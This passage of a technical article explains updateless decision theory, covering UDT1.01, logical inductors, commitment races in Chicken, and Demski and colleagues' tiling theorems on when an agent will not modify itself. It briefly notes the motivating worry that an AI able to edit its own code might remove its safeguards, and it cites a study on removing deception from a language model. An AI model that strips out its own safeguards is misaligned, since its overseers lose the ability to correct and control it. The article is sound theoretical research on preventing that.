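where c is a constant, p(h′) is the probability that the policy takes action 1 in situation h′, and the sum runs over all situations. The number m(h′) is the influence of the agent's choice at h′ on what happens at h. Suppose that switching from action 0 to action 1 raises the chance of a signal by 0.03 in one situation and by 0.05 in another. Then switching both raises it by 0.08, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Influences can be negative, and their absolute sizes make up the *influence measure*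 of h.

By Diffractor's formula, describing a locally affine environment with ten steps takes about 4.2 million numbers, while a general description takes more than 10^308. An agent could need only roughly 2,000 numbers, up to a constant factor, if it tracked just how each possible choice affects its present expected utility, and not how those effects come about.

Most environments aren't locally affine, but a locally affine one can approximate them near a given policy, as a tangent approximates a curve. Far from that policy, the approximation may give "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. The strong version of the condition requires probabilities between 0 and 1 for every policy, which limits the total influence on any situation. The chance of a signal is highest if the agent takes action 1 wherever the influence is positive and action 0 elsewhere, and lowest if the agent does the reverse.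 These two chances differ by the sum of the absolute influences, so that sum can't exceed 1.

A common worry about UDT is that an agent will stick forever to a foolish plan it made before it knew anything. This happens in an environment that rewards exactly one plan. However much the agent learns, every choice still seems to have a large influence on what happened at the start, so the agent never deviates. The limit on influence excludes such an environment, because influence can't be high everywhere.

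As a rough guide, Diffractor compares the prior probability of reaching a situation with the situation's influence on the start. The ordinary consequences of the choice dominate if the probability is greater, but if the influence is greater, the agent acts as its earliest self would have wanted. Under the strong condition, the influences on the start sum to at most 1, so the probabilities of the situations in which influence is greater do too. The agent therefore expects to defer to its earliest self no more than once in its history. This bound doesn't protect an agent that ends up in a history it thought very improbable. A full account would also have to include influences on every other situation.

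Adding up probabilities is not the same as adding up utilities, as Diffractor's Surprise Game makes clear. An agent can accept a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 for catching the monster unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 0.5625. Each probability changes in a straight line with p, but the utility follows a curve. UDT 1.0 can therefore go wrong even in a locally affine environment.

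Diffractor's remedy uses the slope, 0.5 − 2p, where p is the agent's estimate of how likely it is to fight. The agent fights if the slope is positive, meaning a little more fighting would help, and otherwise plays safe. An agent with good beliefs about itself then can't become certain of either action, because certainty of one would make it take the other. Its estimate stays near 1/4, and it fights about a quarter of the time.

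Following the slope leads only to a local optimum. In the button game, an agent that gives the other press more than a 2/3 chance of being red would do worse by shifting a little towards green, so it stays stuck on red, as under UDT 1.0. Diffractor accepts that the method can miss the best policy and hopes that it will rarely get stuck when there are very many situations in which to adjust the policy.

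### The rule and its optimality claim

UDT1.01 scores an action by adding up four kinds of term, which don't all use the same stage of the agent's beliefs. *Causal* terms cover effects on the future and use the agent's present beliefs. *Retrocausal* terms cover effects on the agent's past through someone's prediction, and use the beliefs from the past stage that the prediction affected. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, for example, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only after predicting that the traveller will pay on reaching town. *Acausal* terms cover effects in other branches, as in counterfactual mugging, and use the beliefs from the latest stage at which the agent did not yet know which branch would occur.

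The remaining terms are a correction that Diffractor hadn't expected to need. An early commitment can itself have effects, because others may see it and respond. Without the correction, a later stage would ignore those effects and misestimate the value of its options in a way the earlier stage could predict.

Demski's method uses one cut-off, f(n), for every purpose. For each effect, UDT1.01 uses the beliefs the agent had at the best-informed stage when it still had a reason to care about that effect. In the example with the digit of π, this is the last stage before the agent calculated the digit. Past beliefs don't bind the agent absolutely, because causal effects can outweigh a promise if they turn out to be far larger than the agent expected when it made the promise.

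Diffractor claims that UDT1.01 is optimal for small changes to how an agent selects algorithms. The agent can start with any rule that assigns an algorithm, possibly at random, to each situation it can plan for. That algorithm then processes the information the agent didn't plan for. If the agent switches to UDT1.01 with a small probability in one of these situations, it does at least as well as if it switched to any other algorithm with the same probability. The proof assumes finitely many possible signals and actions at each step.

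Diffractor calls the other assumptions "concerningly strong". The one that the posts call most critical and dubious supports the general argument for deciding later. Under this assumption, committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action if it waits. The assumption fails when a weak opponent can see a commitment made now but can't foresee a later choice, and when the later self's estimates will be predictably bad.

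In December 2025, the index of *UDT1.01* still listed only five of the ten planned posts, and the algorithm was planned for the eighth. Readers can't check the proof without the exact rule and the full assumptions, so the claim is best treated as an announced result.

### Why a logical inductor doesn't simply fit

UDT1.01 requires beliefs that the agent can query on demand. The agent may need to ask an earlier stage of itself, "If I take action a in situation h, how does that change expected utility now?" The number of such questions grows exponentially with the number of signals. The fifth post of *UDT1.01* gives several reasons why an ordinary logical inductor can't answer them.

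On any day, the inductor's traders can write down bets on only a modest number of sentences. Their bets on one sentence may depend on the price of any other, so the inductor can't compute one price without solving the whole market at once. The money a trader bets counts as lost until the bet pays. To enforce the traders' budgets, the inductor would have to add up what each trader would spend across every question that anyone could ask.

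Diffractor's repair groups sentences by length. A trader starts with some money at the shortest length and moves on to longer ones. When it bets on a sentence, it may look only at the prices of sentences that are no longer than that one, on the same day or earlier. At each length, it decides how much to bet, how much to leave there for the next day, and how much to carry to the next length. It can't spend money it hasn't brought to that length. Each length has finitely many sentences, so the inductor can find any price by solving a finite number of finite problems.

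The inductor can now work out what it would have believed at an early stage about a question that nobody had yet asked. This might allow more computation than an early stage should have, since a longer question gets more computing time. Diffractor finds the extra time harmless if it grows only in proportion to the question's length. Naming the trillionth digit of π takes about a dozen symbols, which gives the agent far too little time to calculate the digit, so it still pays Omega. If Omega instead bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can tell almost as soon as it has read the number, so it does not pay.

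Even this didn't make the inductor work inside UDT1.01. Diffractor reports getting lost in technical difficulties and encourages others to try.

Demski and colleagues propose treating an agent's entire list of beliefs as its observation, because its beliefs change as it thinks in ways that its sensory data don't record. UDT must then assign a probability to each belief state the agent might reach, which creates a related problem of size. A sentence that describes the whole state has to list every sentence the market has priced, along with its price. This makes it far longer than any sentence on the list, so the market has no price for it.

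Sam Eisenstat's response is Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues outline from unpublished work. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices obey the basic rules of probability. Tautologies have price 1, and the price of "A or B" is the sum of their prices if A and B are mutually exclusive. Sentences that the market trades count as small, and all others as large. Eisenstat adds rules for the large sentences, some of which describe future belief states, so that the market's price changes can be read as ordinary Bayesian updates.

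A change in price counts as an update only if today's price is the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. If a claim's price is 0.5 today, tomorrow's could be 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Each possible belief state is then something the agent might observe, and UDT can plan for it.

UDT also needs a value for how well things go if the agent takes action a in belief state Q, which the solution to the size problem doesn't supply. Demski and colleagues suggest two requirements that might extend an agent's sensible opinions about small sentences to large ones. First, the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. Second, an agent that believes something about every x should believe it about each particular case, even if the sentence describing that case is enormous. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would make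 UDT 1.0 workable for an agent with limited computation. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT, though "not a very good one".

### Soto's objection

Soto came to doubt that any such construction could remove the difficulty. His essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that an agent gains from letting its actions depend on what it learns, but also gains from *not* doing so, because other agents can exploit the dependence. Which gain is larger varies from fact to fact. The agent has to judge this from its prior before it has learned much, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior.

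Soto's main example is the game of Chicken. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 2 and the other gets 0. Two drivers who swerve get 1 each, and a crash costs each of them 10. If one driver is known to watch the other and react, the other goes straight, and the first has to swerve for 0. Committing in advance to go straight is worth

2d − 10(1 − d) = 12d − 10

where d is the probability that the other will swerve. This beats 0 whenever d is above 5/6. If both drivers put d at 0.9, each expects 0.8 from committing. Both commit, and both lose 10. Each has followed the plan that looked best from its prior, and each might have avoided the crash by thinking about the other first. Forum writers call this a commitment race.

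Soto argues that an agent that learns everything and then decides which facts to use faces the same problem in making that decision. If the decision depends on all the facts, others can exploit it. Otherwise, the agent is still making it from the prior.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier timeless decision theory prompted Dai to propose UDT, objected to describing an updateless agent as afraid of information. He says such an agent responds to information as its past self would have wanted and never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agrees and says his argument already allowed for this. An updateless driver can learn that the other is going straight without changing its plan. Soto worries instead that two agents with different priors may have committed to incompatible plans. The example supports this concern, since both drivers crash no matter how much they learn after committing.

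Another commenter proposed that an updateless driver should sometimes refuse to swerve for a bully who has committed to going straight. If the drivers tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would expect 1. If the victim goes straight with probability s, the bully expects 2 − 12s, which is less than 1 when s is above 1/12. At that probability, the victim loses about 0.83 on average if the bully ignores the threat. Soto answers that the other driver may have a different idea of what is fair and may punish anyone who doesn't share it. Whether the threat works therefore again depends on the priors.

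A more modest proposal is to update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It pays Omega if the coin is real but refuses if the coin is a digit of π it has calculated, and the commenter who suggested the proposal accepted that loss. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. The commenter replied that an agent with a prior over possible universes and a defined channel for observations has such a line built in, which seems right. Soto's other worry, that agents without this restriction may exploit agents with it, is harder to dismiss.

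Soto and one reader also disagreed about what problem updatelessness is supposed to solve. Soto had written that causal and evidential agents are unstable, because they want to commit to paying Omega and then don't pay. The reader pointed to *sophisticated* choosers, who take their own later choices into account when they plan. They never plan to pay Omega, so they don't depart from a plan when they refuse. Dai replied that such an agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it could do so before the coin landed. Soto said this was the instability he had in mind, and the reader asked why an agent's wish to bind itself should count against its decision theory.

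Soto wrote the essay partly to dispute the idea that superintelligent AI systems will cooperate easily because they will be updateless. He puts the chance that most of them would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and avoid commitment races below 50%. A commenter said that the real obstacle was game theory, not updatelessness, and Soto largely agreed.

His conclusion allows for methods that suit particular priors or environments. He calls Diffractor's results promising but notes that they assume not too much information is harmful to learn. In Chicken, the harm can be severe, because a driver's whole payoff may depend on what its opponent predicts it would do after learning the opponent's plan.

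## Whether an agent must know its own best policy

An agent that hasn't yet worked out its policy can still be certain of the rule it follows, and may have a fair idea of how well that rule will serve it. An agent that knows its own action may be unable to assign values to the alternatives. But to prove that an updateless agent can trust its later choices, one has to assume that it knows its rule and can estimate very accurately what will result from following it.

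### The action, the rule and the value

A chess player about to think for ten minutes can say in advance that she will play whichever move she ranks highest, but she can't yet say which move that will be. She may still have an opinion about how good it will be, for example that it will lead to a win.

An agent knows its action at observation o if, for example, p(π∗(o) = red) = 1. It knows its rule, here UDT 1.0, if

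p(π∗(o) = argmax over a of E(u | π∗(o) = a)) = 1

The argmax in this formula describes an action, and the agent's action can fit that description even if the agent can't name it. The agent knows the value of its choice if its expected utility, given only that its action fits the description, equals its highest expected utility given any named action.

An agent that knows its rule can work out its action if it also knows how its options rank. Take the agent in the button game that expects its other press to be red, and so values red at $4.50 and green at $1. Suppose it is certain of two claims:

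1. I press the button with the higher conditional value.
2. Red has a higher conditional value than green.

It follows that the agent presses red. Anything that follows from two claims with probability 1 also has probability 1, so the agent is certain that it presses red. Pressing green therefore has probability zero, which means its conditional value is undefined and claim 2 is no longer a comparison between two numbers.

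To reach this point, the agent only needs estimates good enough to rank the buttons. An agent with ordinary probabilities therefore can't have a defined value for every option if it is certain of its rule and knows which option ranks highest. A tie is an exception, provided the agent doesn't know how it breaks ties.

Exploration avoids the problem by changing the rule so that the agent sometimes takes an action that doesn't rank highest. Treating conditional probability as primitive avoids it by giving up the ratio formula. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent is certain of its rule but doesn't know which action the rule selects.

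This ignorance only has to be present in the prior, because UDT takes its conditional values from the prior, which doesn't change when the agent finishes calculating. The agent has to rank its options in order to choose, so by the end it can know that it will press red. It can still use a prior that gave both buttons a positive probability.

### Trusting a choice one can't foresee

People often rely on choices they can't predict. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how someone plans to some level of detail and trusts their future self to work out the rest. The future self will usually have learned more and thought for longer, and the extra thinking would be pointless if the present self could already predict every choice.

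Research on *tiling* concerns when an agent would leave its later self unchanged. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's description of his project, calls the earlier agent the predecessor and the later one the successor. A set of properties tiles if, when both agents have them, the predecessor never chooses a modification that would remove them from the successor. Causal decision theory does not tile. If Omega will examine a causal agent tomorrow before filling the boxes in Newcomb's problem, the agent will alter itself tonight so that it leaves the small box, because it will then get $1,000 instead of $100.

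Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed a requirement for tiling results in a 2013 draft, which they called the Vingean principle after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A tiling result should allow for a predecessor that can't predict what its successor will do but trusts the successor because of its general properties.

The requirement is hard to meet for agents that act only on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only if its axioms prove the action safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor without knowing what it will do, the agent must prove, for every action, "if the axioms prove this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove that statement only for actions they also prove safe. The agent would therefore have to check the successor's possible actions one at a time,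 which the Vingean principle is meant to avoid.

Trusting the successor without a reason doesn't work either. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent that does this can put off a task forever, because each day it trusts its later self to do it. Ordinary Bayesian theory is also badly suited to the question, because a Bayesian predecessor already knows anything the successor could find out by calculating.

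In March 2025, Demski and colleagues offered what they believed were the first tiling theorems for UDT, with proofs they describe as preliminary sketches. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, though Armstrong had not proved a positive tiling result. The question interests them partly because an AI system that can edit its own code might remove its safeguards.

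### The theorem for whole policies

The paper singles out actions by which an agent changes its own policy, such as a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron. Each self-modifying action aₘ has a counterpart, âₘ, in which the robot makes the same motions but changes nothing, so an outsider can't tell the two apart.

Any policy that includes self-modification can be rewritten without it by replacing a self-modifying action with its look-alike and writing into the policy the actions that the modification would have forced. Repeating this until no self-modification remains gives the *effective policy*, eff(π). The paper assumes that this process always ends and gives the same result, which excludes endless loops of modification and conflicting modifications.

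Its first assumption, Policy Fairness, is that only effective behaviour matters:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π∗ = π₁) = E(u | π∗ = π₂)

A fair world can punish an agent for walking east, because the agent could walk in another direction, but not for running on the wrong processor or being written in C++. Any tiling theorem needs some such assumption, because an environment could otherwise reward agents for altering themselves. The assumption also excludes some ordinary reasons for self-modification, such as saving the effort of a later calculation.

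By Theorem 1, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy under Policy Fairness. This is because a self-modifying policy behaves identically to its effective policy, which contains no self-modification, so the two have the same value. In the button game, "press green, and rewire myself to press green next time" and pressing green twice are both worth $10.

The proof is correct if every policy has a defined value, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy in one maximization, so the agent never has to trust a later choice when making an earlier one. Even if the agent repeats the calculation at each observation, it hardly reasons about its other choices. Demski and colleagues also consider this design unrealistic for a capable agent, because a real agent has to do new work when it meets a new situation.

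### Assuming that good policies consist of good actions

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better because it chooses one policy point while uncertain about the others. But that uncertainty can give it a reason to modify itself. If the agent that values red at $4.50 and green at $1 gets a third option, to press green now and force itself to press green next time, it takes that option because it is worth $10.

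Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. If a policy π is at least as good as the agent's actual policy overall, then at every observation o the action π(o) must look at least as good as the agent's actual action:

if E(u | π∗ = π) ≥ E(u | π∗ = the actual policy), then E(u | π∗(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π∗(o) = the actual action)

In the original game, the agent that presses red twice violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is worth $10, more than the $5 from its actual policy, but a green press considered on its own looks worse than a red one.

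Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at o. Its actual policy would then modify itself at o, and by Policy Fairness, the effective version of that policy is equally good. Policy Coordination then implies that the ordinary action the effective version takes at o looks at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

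This proof is also valid, but its conclusion rests almost entirely on the assumption. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They wanted the agent's trust in its decisions to come from what it knows about how it makes them.

### The theorem that uses knowledge of the rule

Theorem 3 replaces the general assumption about coordination with more specific ones. Suppose a program runs a small restaurant. In the morning it orders either fish or vegetables. At noon, with no record of the order, it prints a menu offering either stew or salad. The prior implies these values:

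| w(a, a′) | Print stew | Print salad |
|---|---|---|
| Order fish | 9 | 4 |
| Order vegetables | 3 | 6 |

In the morning (observation o), the program can also modify itself. For example, it can order fish and make itself print the salad menu at noon (observation ō).

Under Limited Self-Modification, each self-modifying action aₘ changes exactly one policy point, at a different observation. The action it forces there, ā, can't be self-modifying, so one modification never triggers another.

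Fine-Grained Fairness gives the self-modifying action its value:

E(u | π∗(o) = aₘ) = w(âₘ, ā)

Ordering fish and forcing salad is therefore worth 4, the same as ordering fish when the program would have printed the salad menu anyway.

Knowledge of Decision Procedure means that the program is certain, at every observation, of the rule given by the earlier formula. The program doesn't have to know what it will order or print.

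For Action Coordination, let J stand for the noon action in the best pair:

J = argmax over a′ of (max over a of w(a, a′))

Here a ranges over the morning actions that aren't self-modifying. In the table the best pair is fish and stew, so J is stew. The assumption is

p(argmax over a′ of E(u | π∗(ō) = a′) = J) = 1

In words, the program is certain that the noon action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair. Suppose it expects to order fish with probability 0.8, whichever menu it prints. Stew is then worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8 and salad 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4, so stew, which belongs to the best pair, also looks best at noon. If the program expected to order vegetables with probability 0.8, stew would be worth 4.2 and salad 5.6. Salad would then look best at noon, and the program would be in the same kind of trap as the agent that presses red.

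Faith in Joint Argmax concerns the value of the choice:

max over a of E(u | π∗(o) = a and π∗(ō) = J) ≥ max over a and a′ of w(a, a′)

On the left, J is a description, so the condition is "at noon I take whatever action belongs to the best pair". The right side is the highest number in the table. The program must expect at least 9 when it supposes that it makes the best order and takes J at noon, even if it can't say what J is. (The paper's version covers any subset of morning actions, but the proof uses only those that aren't self-modifying.)

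The proof is a chain in which no quantity is lower than the one before. The table follows it for two self-modifying actions.

| Quantity | Fish, forcing salad | Fish, forcing stew | Reason for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the self-modifying action | 4 | 9 | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| Best order, given the forced menu | 6 | 9 | The program may choose the order |
| Best order and menu together | 9 | 9 | It may choose the menu as well |
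| Best order, given that the menu is J | At least 9 | At least 9 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| Best order, given that the menu is the one that looks best at noon | Unchanged | Unchanged | Action Coordination |
| Best order, with no condition on the menu | Unchanged | Unchanged | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The last quantity is the value of the program's best ordinary order, so no self-modifying action can be worth more. (The printed proof calls Faith in Joint Argmax "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and Action Coordination "Weak Action Coordination".)

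The theorem excludes only a strict preference for self-modification. If the program's best order is worth exactly 9, then ordering fish and forcing stew is also worth 9, and the program might still modify itself, depending on how it breaks ties.

The last two steps also rely on an assumption the paper doesn't state, that the prior gives the best order a positive probability. Both steps change or drop a condition on the grounds that the program is certain of something, which is valid for any order with positive probability. But if the prior gives ordering vegetables probability 0, a claim can have probability 1 and still be false in every case where the program orders them.

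An appendix gives an earlier version, Theorem 4, with a more demanding coordination assumption. This assumption requires that learning what the agent does at one observation never changes which action looks best at the other. The restaurant example violates it, because stew is the better menu with fish, but salad is better with vegetables. When the assumption holds, the conclusion is stronger: each self-modifying action is no better than its own look-alike, whereas Theorem 3 shows only that it is no better than the best ordinary action.

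### How much the agent has to know about the value

Demski and colleagues regard Theorem 3 as a Vingean result because the agent knows its future actions only by description. But they criticize Faith in Joint Argmax as "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", comparing it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The agent doesn't have to know its later action, but its estimate of the value must be at least as high as if it did.

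An agent that falls slightly short has a reason to modify itself. Suppose that comparing the restaurant's four values takes a long calculation, so the prior gives stew a probability of only 0.8, whatever the order. Ordering fish is then worth

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8

while ordering fish and forcing stew is worth 9. The program modifies itself, although the rule would have picked stew at noon anyway. It can be certain of its rule and of Action Coordination and still do this. If r is the probability of stew given fish, ordering fish is worth 4 + 5r. Self-modification therefore gains the program 5(1 − r), which is still 0.05 when r is 0.99.

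The same calculation shows that Faith in Joint Argmax is a stronger assumption than the chess comparison suggests, at least if the agent's beliefs obey the ordinary laws of probability. Given the other assumptions, the program is certain that it takes J at noon, so supposing that it does changes nothing. The left side of the inequality is then the value of its best order. That value is an average of the entries in one row, weighted by the probability of each menu, and an average can't exceed the largest entry. The average can equal 9 only if all the weight is on entries equal to 9. The program must therefore be certain, supposing it orders fish, that it prints the stew menu.

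Once it is certain of that, "fish and salad" has probability zero, and the ratio formula no longer gives the 4 in the table. If all four pairs kept a positive probability, the assumptions could be consistent only if one of the orders were worth the table's maximum with every menu. The noon choice would then make no difference to a program that had made that order. So an agent with an ordinary prior must either know its later action, at least on the supposition that it acts well now, and get the missing values from somewhere else, or apply the theorem only to cases where the later action doesn't matter.

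An agent with limited computation has a little more freedom, because its beliefs may still be inconsistent. It might have learned from experience that ordering fish brings 9 while still giving stew a probability of 0.8. The proof doesn't require the value of fish to be the average of its row. But the two beliefs imply different prices for the same bet, and a trader could profit from the difference. A logical inductor can have such an inconsistency for a while, but not if traders can efficiently exploit it forever.

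The draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* similarly says that the agent must not know which action its argmax selects, yet must know that action's value. It proposes letting the estimate of that value fall short by an amount that shrinks as the agent learns.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

The assumptions of Theorem 3 also place one expectation inside another. An agent can be certain that it takes the action with the highest conditional value only if it has beliefs about its own conditional values, so its prior must assign probabilities to statements about that same prior.

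Unrestricted self-knowledge of this kind leads to contradictions. Let L be the sentence "My prior gives L a probability below one half", and suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. Then it cannot consistently give L any probability. If it gives L less than one half, it knows that L is true and should give it probability 1. If it gives L one half or more, it knows that L is false and should give it probability 0.

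Demski and colleagues point to a framework by Paul Christiano and others that allows a probability distribution to describe itself without contradiction. They say restating the theorem in this framework would be an improvement, but the result would still be somewhat unrealistic because the framework isn't computable in practice. The framework lets an agent know its own probabilities to any desired precision but not exactly. This deals with sentences like L, but an agent with near-exact knowledge could still usually rank its options and deduce its action.

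Logical induction also has useful properties for reasoning about oneself. Demski and colleagues think both weaknesses, the nested expectations and the strength of Faith in Joint Argmax, call for a realistic theory of logical uncertainty. They don't yet have a tiling theorem based on such a theory.

### Looser limits on self-modification

Theorem 3 covers very few ways of changing oneself. It excludes replacing the whole decision procedure, starting a series of further changes, and making a change that depends on the agent's present policy. Demski and colleagues call the restrictions "obviously severe" and expect that later work can relax them considerably, but they think some limits will remain for agents that learn from experience. If a modification permanently changes infinitely many later choices, the agent never finishes observing its consequences.

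The theorem also assumes that self-modification is a separate kind of action and that it always works as intended. Demski's *Communication & Trust* (2025) drops this assumption and gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as he explains in *Understanding Trust Project Update*. For example, a robot that walks through a strong magnetic field may unintentionally change its later choices. Demski describes the paper as an incremental improvement.

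Scott Garrabrant suggested improving the earlier theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate. According to notes that Demski published under his username, abramdemski (2025), Garrabrant became interested in the idea after hearing Demski talk about those theorems at a conference. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he restarted the formal version several times.

Communication can make coordination easier by providing more information for the later choice. Suppose the restaurant program can leave itself a note recording the morning's order. The policy can then give one menu for the note "fish" and another for the note "vegetables". The program no longer has to guess at noon what it ordered, so if there is any chance that it orders fish, stew is the better response to "fish", provided that this choice gives it no evidence about its other choices. In the morning, however, ordering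 fish is still worth only 4 + 5r, where r is now the probability that the program responds to the note "fish" by printing stew. If the program might ignore the note, it therefore still has a reason to force the choice.

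## Branch independence and the prices it supplies

An updateless agent doesn't have to treat every decision like a meeting with Omega. In the umbrella example, planning for each sky in advance led to the same behaviour as looking up, updating and then choosing. Demski and colleagues explain when this happens by splitting expected utility into branches:

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o)

Here φ is the policy point under consideration, such as "I carry an umbrella if it is cloudy". The sum runs over a set of observations of which exactly one will occur. Each branch contributes its probability times the expected utility within it, both conditional on φ being true.

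### When an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated

Suppose the agent is deciding what to do at observation o₁. If its choice makes no difference to the probability of any branch, or to the expected utility of any branch except o₁'s own, then two options φ and φ′ differ in value by

p(o₁) × [E(u | φ, o₁) − E(u | φ′, o₁)]

The agent therefore ranks its options exactly as it would after updating on o₁, provided o₁ has positive probability. Demski and colleagues require only that the two outside effects be negligible, and they conclude that UDT behaves as if it had updated "unless it thinks it has a good reason not to". They note that Dai had observed similar conditions in 2009.

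Counterfactual mugging violates the condition on utilities, because paying on heads changes the value of the tails branch from $0 to $100. Transparent Newcomb violates the condition on probabilities, because a policy of leaving the small box when the large one is seen to be empty makes the agent less likely to see it empty. Demski and colleagues compare an updateless agent to a utilitarian who maximizes the total welfare of the agent's possible selves. On this comparison, the agent can act as if it had updated when its choice matters to only one of those selves.

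The smaller p(o₁) is, the smaller an effect on other branches must be to be negligible. If an observation has probability 1/1000 and the right action there gains $10, the choice adds one cent to expected utility under the prior. A two-cent effect on the other branches would outweigh that gain, but an agent that had updated on the observation would count the full $10 and ignore the two cents.

These effects also depend entirely on the agent's prior. An agent that starts out convinced that its choice of breakfast on wet days determines how well it does on dry days will choose its breakfast accordingly, even if no Omega is involved.

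### A mugging with evidence about the coin

Demski and colleagues illustrate the condition with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin may be biased. Every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration flips before the final flip. As before, Omega asks for $10 if the final flip lands heads, and may pay $100 if it lands tails.

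With this prior, an agent that has seen k heads in n flips assigns probability h = (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. Before any flips, h is 1/2, and after ten heads in a row it is 11/12.

In Version A, Omega bases its payment on what the agent would have done after the demonstration flips it *actually* saw. A policy of paying after those flips is worth 100 − 110h, the same as when Omega used a digit of π, so paying is right when h is below 10/11.

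In Version B, Omega considers every sequence of demonstration flips the agent might have seen. If the final flip lands tails, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying across those sequences. The prior probability of tails on the final flip is 1/2, so paying after a given sequence adds 0.5 × 100 − 10h, or 50 − 10h, for each unit of that sequence's probability.

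| Demonstration flips | h | Value of paying, Version A | Value of paying, Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | $45 | $45 |
| 8 heads | 9/10 | $1 | $41 |
| 9 heads | 10/11 | $0 | $40.91 |
| 10 heads | 11/12 | −$0.83 | $40.83 |

An agent that has just watched ten heads refuses to pay in Version A and pays in Version B, because Omega reasons differently in the two versions. In Version A, paying after ten heads doesn't affect what happens in the branches where the agent saw another sequence, or how likely any sequence is. Both conditions hold, so the agent acts as if it had updated on the demonstration. It still doesn't update on the final flip, because each branch contains one possibility where Omega asks for money and another where Omega may give the agent money. In Version B, deciding to pay after ten heads raises the chance of a prize after every other sequence as well.

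Demski and colleagues add that the agent in Version B treats the final flip as fair. Under the formula above, doing so gives the right decision for their stakes but not for all stakes, because the evidence still affects how often the agent expects to lose its $10. With a prize of $15, paying would add 7.5 − 10h, so the agent would refuse once h exceeded 3/4. Their statement is exact if Omega instead averages over the sequences the agent would see in games that end in heads, because paying then gains the agent $100 for every $10 it loses, whichever sequence it has seen.

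The example is meant to show how an updateless agent could cope with a bad prior, such as a logical inductor's earliest prices. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to rely on the results of its later calculations, as the agent in Version A relies on the demonstration flips, unless someone like Omega gives it a reason not to. They don't yet have a construction that guarantees this.

### Independence between choices

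The draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* uses a condition that sounds similar but concerns the agent's choices rather than its observations. It is unsigned and undated, though it cites a manuscript from September 2025, and nobody appears to have publicly reviewed or discussed it. It is on the personal website of Ed, an alignment researcher and mathematics doctoral student. He lists a "cyclic ablation paper" among his projects, so he is probably Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), a study of whether deception can be removed from a language model. The draft relies on a companion, the "FGJ document", which doesn't seem to be publicly available.

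Its branch independence says that for any two observations o and ō that a self-modifying action might connect, and for all actions a and a′,

P(a′ at ō | a at o) = P(a′ at ō)

and, in the other direction,

P(a at o | a′ at ō) = P(a at o)

In the restaurant example, where a program orders fish or vegetables in the morning and prints a menu of stew or salad at noon, this means that the order and the menu are no evidence about each other. The program makes both observations on the same day, so they aren't branches in the sense of the sum above. Treating them as branches would count the day twice.

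Suppose the program is certain that it orders fish and prints stew, a combination that earns 9. To calculate the expected value of ordering vegetables, it needs the probability of stew given vegetables, but the ratio formula gives 0/0. Vegetables earn 3 with stew and 6 with salad, so their expected value could be anything from 3 to 6. Branch independence sets this probability equal to the unconditional probability of stew, which is 1, so the expected value of ordering vegetables is 3.

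For a logical inductor, this replaces a price the market can't test with one it can. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists "untaken actions are not observable" as the first obstacle. An unconditional bet on the menu settles every day, unlike a bet conditional on ordering vegetables.

Branch independence, however, only determines how much weight each entry in a row of the value table receives. It doesn't supply the 3, which is the value of vegetables *and* stew. The program gives that pair probability zero too, so the number has to come from someone who knows the restaurant business or from a period of exploration.

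The draft also describes the condition as a factorization, P(a and a′) = P(a) × P(a′). For actions with positive probability, the two descriptions agree. But if the agent is certain of both its choices, the factorization holds automatically, because both sides are 1 for the pair it chooses and 0 for every other pair. The factorization then doesn't constrain the agent's beliefs conditional on an untaken action. The version with conditional probabilities does, but only by stipulating one of the many sets of conditional beliefs that a Popper function would allow.

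With a different habit, the stipulation can lower the program's earnings. If the program is certain that it orders vegetables and prints salad, it earns 6. Under branch independence, it evaluates ordering fish as if it would still print salad. That combination earns only 4, so the program keeps ordering vegetables and never earns the 9 for fish and stew. It would have switched if it had thought that ordering fish gave even a 41% chance of stew.

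### Lemma 4 and Newcomb's problem

The draft's larger aim is to preserve Theorem 3, the tiling result that relies on the agent's knowledge of its rule, for an agent that is still learning. It first shows that if the agent's estimate falls short of Faith in Joint Argmax by ε, the agent gains at most ε by self-modifying, so errors don't grow through the proof. It then argues that, under its assumptions about learning, the average shortfall goes to zero.

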